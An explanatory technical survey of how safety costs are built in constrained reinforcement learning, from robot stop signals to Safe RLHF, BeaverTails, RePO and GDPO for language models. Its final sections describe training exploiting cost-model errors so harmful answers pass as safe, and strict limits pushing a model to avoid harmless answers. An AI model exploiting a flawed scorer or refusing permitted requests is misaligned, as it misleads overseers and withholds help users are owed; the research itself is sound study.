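Suppose the predictions after three steps are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8, and the supervisor stops the robot at the third. The changes are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and the final correction adds 0.2 to the last one, so the costs are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, which add up to 1. If another episode has predictions of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2 and is never stopped, its costs are 0.1, 0.3 and −0.4, which add up to 0. The negative cost reflects the robot getting out of a risky situation.

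These costs always total 1 in a stopped episode, so unlike the negative costs that He and colleagues tried, they can't cancel out a violation.

The main theorem also relies on the fixed total. If redistribution leaves each episode's total unchanged, it also leaves each policy's expected total unchanged. The same policies are therefore feasible, and the same policy is best. The Lagrangian objective is also unchanged for any policy and multiplier. This holds even if the network predicts badly, because the final correction restores the total.

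Gelo and colleagues define their constraint using discounted costs but sum undiscounted costs in their proof. With a discount factor of 0.99, moving a cost of 1 from step 100 to step 50 raises its discounted value from 0.37 to 0.61, which could push a policy over its discounted budget.

The theorem also doesn't show that the costs are assigned to the right steps. Splitting each stop signal equally over the whole episode would also preserve the totals. Whether the costs are useful depends on the network's predictions, which can only be judged by experiment.

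Gelo and colleagues tested the method on simulated motorway driving and on a robot arm that must avoid a spherical region, with 5,000 recorded episodes for each. They report that it cut violation rates to roughly a fifth, with no statistically significant loss of reward. But they used only five training runs per method, so their test could easily miss a moderate loss. For every method, they also trained several policies and evaluated the one with the fewest violations, so a typical policy might do worse.

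In the driving task, a cost critic trained on the raw stop signal predicted almost no cost until the car was at the point of violation. With the redistributed cost, predictions rose gradually as the car approached traffic. These predictions resemble a proximity cost, although nobody supplied one. Gelo and colleagues caution that the network learns which situations tend to come before a stop, not which actions cause it. If a car always brakes just before a collision, the network could therefore assign a cost to braking.

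### Remembered violations and comparisons

MICE, a method published in January 2026, addresses a different problem, the tendency of cost critics to underestimate future cost. This can happen because training favours actions with low predicted costs, including those whose predictions are too low. If two actions each lead to one violating step, but the critic predicts a cost of 0.6 for the first and 1.4 for the second, the policy will move towards the first. MICE stores unsafe states and adds a cost near them, which raises predictions that are too low.

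The added cost measures closeness to past violations, so it can rise before another one occurs. It doesn't measure how serious those violations were. As with any proximity cost, the agent may also avoid safe states that resemble unsafe ones.

Another option is to ask people which of two episodes was safer. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that if the episodes have total costs $C_A$ and $C_B$, a person judges A to be safer with probability

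$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{C_A - C_B}}$$

Under a Bradley-Terry model, if two violations have costs of 1 and 3, the probability that a labeller judges the second to be worse is 88%. A comparison between two violations therefore gives some information about which was worse, which two "unsafe" labels do not. But adding 10 to both costs leaves the probability unchanged, so comparisons alone don't show where the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour lies.

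*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) argues that this model underestimates risk because safety costs are heavy-tailed, meaning a few episodes are far worse than the rest. Such episodes may be hard to score because, under the formula, a cost difference of 5 already makes the preference 99.3% certain, so a difference of 50 would produce almost the same answers. The paper modifies the model to counter the underestimation.

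### What the labels leave open

Suppose every hazard in the training layouts has a vase that fills it, so the robot touches a vase exactly when it enters a hazard. A supervisor labels both events "unsafe". Three rules fit every label, but they don't all give the same label to touching a vase on open floor.

| Possible rule | Outside the hazard | Inside the hazard, touching the vase | Touching a vase on open floor |
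|---|---|---|---|
| Keep out of hazards | Safe | Unsafe | Safe |
| Don't touch vases | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Do neither | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |

More episodes in the same layouts would not settle the question. If $h$ and $v$ are the indicator costs for hazards and vases, any cost of the form

$$c = w h + (1 - w) v, \qquad 0 \le w \le 1$$

gives the same number at every training step, because $h$ and $v$ are always equal. No method can work out $w$ from these labels, however it assigns costs to individual steps. SABRE would at least notice the problem if all three rules were among its candidates. They disagree about the vase on open floor, so the robot would not touch it before getting a label.

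Layouts that place some vases outside hazards would help. If the robot sometimes touched a vase outside a hazard and sometimes entered a hazard with no vase in it, and both were labelled "unsafe", the labels and sensor readings together would show that each is forbidden. The supervisor could also name the broken rule, which would give each constraint its own label.

Severity is harder to recover from these labels. Suppose a supervisor stops a robot whenever it rolls into a puddle or off a staircase. Both episodes end with a cost of 1, even if the fall is a thousand times worse than the puddle. A method that predicts the stops perfectly would therefore still give both episodes the same total cost.

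Safe-or-unsafe labels can reveal how severe different violations are if the supervisor tolerates some of them. If a supervisor accepts up to five steps in a puddle but rejects any episode with a fall, the labels show that one fall counts for more than five steps in a puddle. TraCeS allows for this kind of judgement, but its experiments used binary hidden costs, so they don't show how well it would recover such differences in severity.

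Disagreement between supervisors can also carry some information. If 60% of them call a puddle unsafe and 99% call a fall unsafe, the credits would be 0.4 and 0.01, and the costs 0.9 and 4.6. These costs measure agreement, though, and supervisors may agree just as strongly about a minor violation that is easy to see.

Low and colleagues suggest that future methods could ask for severity levels, and Gelo and colleagues also list severity feedback as future work. Asking for severity would bring back the concern that people may not grade consistently. Asking which rule was broken avoids this concern, since the supervisor only has to choose between two stop buttons instead of pressing a single one.

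## Does the same loss occur when language models are trained on safety rules?

Much of the same loss occurs when language models are trained on safety rules. A widely used method from 2023 combines labels for 14 harm categories into one cost with one multiplier. Comparisons between answers restore some information about severity, but not about category. The method also limits only the average cost, so very safe answers to some prompts can offset unsafe answers to others.

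A language model can be treated as a policy. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, each action adds a word or part of a word, and an episode is one complete answer. No simulator can measure how helpful or harmful an answer is, so two other neural networks learn to estimate this from human judgements. The reward model scores helpfulness and the cost model scores harmfulness, each with one number for the whole answer. The training program samples prompts, scores the language model's answers, and updates the language model with a Lagrangian method much like the one for the robot. The program also penalises the language model for moving far from its original behaviour, which limits how much its answers can score well because of errors in the two scoring models.

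### From fourteen marks to one sign

In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) collected questions written to provoke harmful answers and had a small language model, Alpaca-7B, answer them. Annotators checked each question and answer as a pair against 14 categories of harm, such as privacy violation, theft and animal abuse, and labelled the pair safe only if it posed no risk in any category. In the larger of the paper's two datasets, about 55% of the labels were "unsafe".

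The table follows three invented answers to someone who wants revenge on a neighbour.

| Answer | Categories marked | Label | Sign used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggest talking to a mediator | None | Safe | −1 |
| Write an insulting note | Offensive language | Unsafe | +1 |
| Explain how to burn down the shed | Violence, property crime | Unsafe | +1 |

The label works like the any-violation cost, but with 14 constraints instead of two. Even the original marks don't record severity, because each category is either marked or not. The sign doesn't show which categories were marked, although the dataset still includes them.

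Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, used labels of this kind to train a cost model, $C$. Annotators also ranked answers to the same prompt by harmfulness. If they judged answer $a$ more harmful than answer $b$, and $s_a$ and $s_b$ are the two signs, the cost model's loss is

$$-\log \sigma(C_a - C_b) - \log \sigma(s_a C_a) - \log \sigma(s_b C_b)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. The last two terms push the costs of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. The first term pushes the more harmful answer's cost above the other's.

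The language model then maximises average reward while keeping its average cost below a limit, and a single multiplier weights the cost. If the model stops explaining arson but starts insulting people more often, the average cost and the multiplier may both stay the same.

### What comparisons put back

Without the ranking term, nothing in the loss would push the cost of the arson answer above that of the insulting note. If both have a cost of 2, the ranking term is 0.69, and it falls to 0.13 when the cost of the arson answer rises to 4. Rankings add the most when both answers are unsafe or both are safe. Annotators had to rank every safe answer as less harmful than every unsafe one, so the safety labels already determine the order when one answer is safe and the other is not.

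The result resembles a signed margin, and the signs fix the boundary between safe and unsafe at zero, but the units differ from those of a robot's margin. Under the model's assumptions, $\sigma(C)$ is the probability that an annotator would call the answer unsafe, so a cost of 3 means a probability of about 95%. A high cost can therefore mean that a violation is obvious rather than serious.

Annotators also compared only answers to the same prompt. They never judged whether instructions for arson were worse than a medical record leaked in reply to a different prompt, so the cost model has to infer this from the signs and from similarities between prompts.

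Ji and colleagues tested what rankings contribute by replacing the cost model with 14 classifiers, one for each category. They set the cost to either the highest or the mean of the 14 probabilities. They then used GPT-4 to compare each trained model's answers with Alpaca-7B's.

| Cost used in training | Preferred for harmlessness | Preferred for helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Cost model with rankings | 82.6% | 85.6% |
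| Highest of 14 probabilities | 64.5% | 74.0% |
| Mean of 14 probabilities | 59.1% | 69.4% |

A weakness of the mean is that an answer with a probability of 0.98 in one category and 0 in the others scores only 0.07. The researchers point out that an answer in several categories isn't necessarily more harmful than an answer in one.

The classifiers' probabilities are also capped at 1, whereas the cost model's output can keep growing with severity. The cap can't fully explain the difference, because Dai and colleagues also tried a safety classifier's uncapped raw scores, and harmlessness still improved much less than with their cost model. Neither experiment shows whether separate categories would help, since both reduced the classifiers' output to one cost. A fairer test would give each category its own ranked cost, budget and multiplier.

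A single cost can still work well. After three rounds of training, human annotators judged 2.45% of the model's answers harmful, down from 53.08% for Alpaca-7B, and the model also became more helpful. Between rounds, Dai and colleagues added prompts that had exposed weaknesses and collected new labels, so the improvement doesn't come from the constraint alone. But when they replaced the adjustable multiplier with fixed weights, none of the seven weights they tried balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well.

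### Later data and methods

*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) expanded the list to 19 categories of harm and added three severity levels. Minor harm is short-lived and needs no outside help. Moderate harm usually breaks a law and needs professional or government intervention. Severe harm affects whole groups, has lasting effects, and needs a national or international response.

They used the levels to train a moderation model, which identified severity with 85% accuracy overall but recognised only 64% of severe cases and 47% of minor ones. They still trained their cost model on safe-or-unsafe labels and pairwise comparisons. Its scores closely followed people's safety grades for individual answers, which suggests that comparisons can recover much of the ordering by severity.

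Language models trained on this dataset beat those trained on the earlier one in 87–92% of harmlessness comparisons. The severity levels can't explain this, because the cost model didn't use them. The new dataset also had clearer answers and more consistent labels.

Two later works use severity directly. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) trains a scoring model on answers ordered by severity. The model ordered pairs of answers much more accurately than the alternatives, mainly because of the severity data. However, two of the three test sets were made with the same procedure as the training pairs, and the tests measured the scoring model rather than a language model trained with it.

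*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes training in which the penalty for an unsafe answer grows with its severity. GPT-5, trained this way, was more helpful than OpenAI's earlier o3 model and safer on requests with both harmless and harmful uses, and its remaining failures were less severe. The training also focuses on whether the answer is safe instead of whether to refuse the request, so either change could explain the improvement.

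Other methods have more safety signals but still combine them. *Mitigating the Safety-utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment via Adaptive Safe Context Learning* (2026) combines five signals, including rewards for safety and for answering sensitive but acceptable questions, into one total reward. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends Dai and colleagues' method to images. Its dataset has 20 detailed harm categories, according to *SGM* (2025), but the method updates one multiplier from one average cost. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses a single cost and multiplier.

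Using separate costs takes more computation with language models, as it does with robots. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that even one learned cost requires training three models. With fourteen cost models, the total would be sixteen, although one network could produce several costs.

### When two requirements count as one

Training can also lose information after the scores are calculated. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to each prompt and normalises their total rewards by subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training encourages each answer.

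Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) give an example in *GDPO* with two answers and two requirements, where meeting each requirement earns a reward of 1. If the first answer meets neither requirement and the second meets one, the total rewards are (0, 1), with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.71. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of (−0.71, 0.71). If the second answer meets both requirements, the totals are (0, 2), with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The advantages are the same, so meeting both requirements gives no larger an advantage than meeting one.

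The proposed remedy is to normalise each reward separately before adding them. The second answer then gets 0.71 for each requirement it meets, for a total of 1.41 if it meets both and 0.71 if it meets only one. A final normalisation across the whole batch keeps the updates a reasonable size without making the two cases identical again.

The original problem is less severe in larger groups. When three answers have totals of 0, 1 and 2, GRPO gives them advantages of −1, 0 and 1, so an answer that meets both requirements gets a higher advantage than an answer that meets one.

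Normalising each reward separately can also lose information. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three answers have rewards of (1, 1, 0) for one requirement and (0, 0, 1) for the other. Every total is 1, so the model learns nothing from the group under GRPO. The separately normalised rewards are (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15), which also cancel when added with equal weights, although they say their method gives non-zero advantages here. Only unequal weights would favour one requirement over the other.

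Normalising costs within a group can also remove information about severity. In a group of two answers, costs of 0 and 1 produce the same normalised values as costs of 0 and 100, even if each cost is normalised separately. A graded cost then works like a binary one that records only which answer was worse.

Separate normalisation does help a multiplier work properly. If every answer in a group has the same reward $R$ and the costs are $c_j$, normalising the total $R - \lambda c_j$ gives

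$$\frac{-\lambda(c_j - \bar c)}{\lambda \, \mathrm{std}(c)} = -\frac{c_j - \bar c}{\mathrm{std}(c)}$$

The multiplier cancels during normalisation, so raising it has no effect on that group. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* avoids this by applying the multipliers only after normalising.

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on tool use, mathematics and programming. On tool use, separate normalisation raised a small model's average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8%, and the share of correctly formatted answers from 76.3% to 80.7%. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation also distinguishes (0, 1) from (0, 2), but the model trained this way gave no correctly formatted answers.

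In mathematics, the models had to answer correctly within a length limit. Across three models and five benchmarks, separate normalisation reduced overlong answers in all 15 cases and raised accuracy in 10. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, it raised one model's accuracy from 50.2% to 53.1% and cut overlong answers from 2.1% to 0.2%. In programming, where the models had to meet three requirements, it reduced bugs and overlong answers on all four benchmarks but barely changed the share of tests passed. None of these experiments involved harmful content, so they don't show how much the method would improve safety.

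### Safe answers that offset unsafe ones

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to have a cost of zero or less, but this is difficult to guarantee, so they limited the average cost instead. Safe answers have negative costs, so they can offset the positive costs of unsafe answers in that average, just as safe steps can offset violations when a signed margin is summed over an episode.

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this "safety compensation". In its example, a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero, although the second answer is unsafe. The cost of −10 may only mean that the first answer is obviously harmless, which does not reduce the harm from the second.

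Their method, RePO, replaces each cost with $\max(0, C)$, which turns the signed margin into a severity cost. The two costs become 0 and 5, which average 2.5. Meeting a limit of zero now requires every answer to be safe, as with a robot's budget of zero. Training optimizes reward on every answer and also reduces cost on the unsafe ones.

Peng and colleagues trained two models with each method. The table gives the average original cost and the share of answers judged safe by the cost model and by GPT-4. The GPT-4 evaluation used a partly different set of prompts.

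| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe: cost model | Safe: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

With Llama3.2-3B, Safe RLHF easily met the average limit even though the cost model classified 23% of the answers as unsafe. RePO reduced this to 8.5% and earned more reward. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to the new cost, but RePO also changes the multiplier, which can now only rise, up to a cap. Some of the improvement may therefore come from a heavier penalty. Testing Safe RLHF with several stricter limits would help separate the two effects.

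An indicator cost would also prevent compensation, and a limit of 0.02 would allow at most 2% of answers to be unsafe on average. But an indicator cost would be the same for an insult as for instructions for arson.

Other methods change what the limit applies to. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee that the trained model meets its limit. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) instead requires the trained model to be no more likely than a reference model to exceed any given cost. For example, if the reference model's answers cost −2 and −1, a model whose answers cost −10 and 5 has a lower average but fails the test, because half its answers cost more than zero and none of the reference model's do. If the reference model is unsafe, a trained model that passes the test can be just as unsafe.

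### When the cost model is wrong

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) points out that averages hide bad episodes in robot benchmarks too. But a robot's cost usually can't be negative, so a safe episode can offset a bad one only with the part of its budget it didn't use. With a budget of 25, it takes nine episodes with zero cost to offset one with a cost of 250. A language model's safe answers can have negative costs, so one answer with a cost of −10 can offset two with costs of 5 each.

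A more basic difference is that a robot simulator can calculate exactly whether the robot is inside a hazard, while the cost of a language model's answer is a prediction. The cost model that Dai and colleagues trained on data from all three rounds classified 85.8% of test answers correctly as safe or unsafe and ranked 70.4% of pairs correctly. Its training labels were also uncertain, since annotators agreed on only 66.5% of safety comparisons.

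These errors matter most when a limit is strict. If the cost model misclassified 14.2% of safe answers, a perfectly safe language model would still appear to give unsafe answers 14.2% of the time. An indicator limit of 2% would then force the language model to avoid many harmless answers, much as a proximity cost can keep a robot out of a safe gap. The error rate on a trained model's answers could be quite different, because many of those answers may be easier to classify than the test answers.

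Missed violations cause the opposite problem, because training favours answers with high reward and low predicted cost, which can include harmful answers that the cost model wrongly scores as safe. Neither a more detailed cost nor a separate multiplier for each category prevents this if the underlying judgement is wrong. New human labels can reveal such mistakes, which is why Dai and colleagues collected more between rounds. Those labels would also need to record category and severity to show which kinds of harm the cost model was missing.
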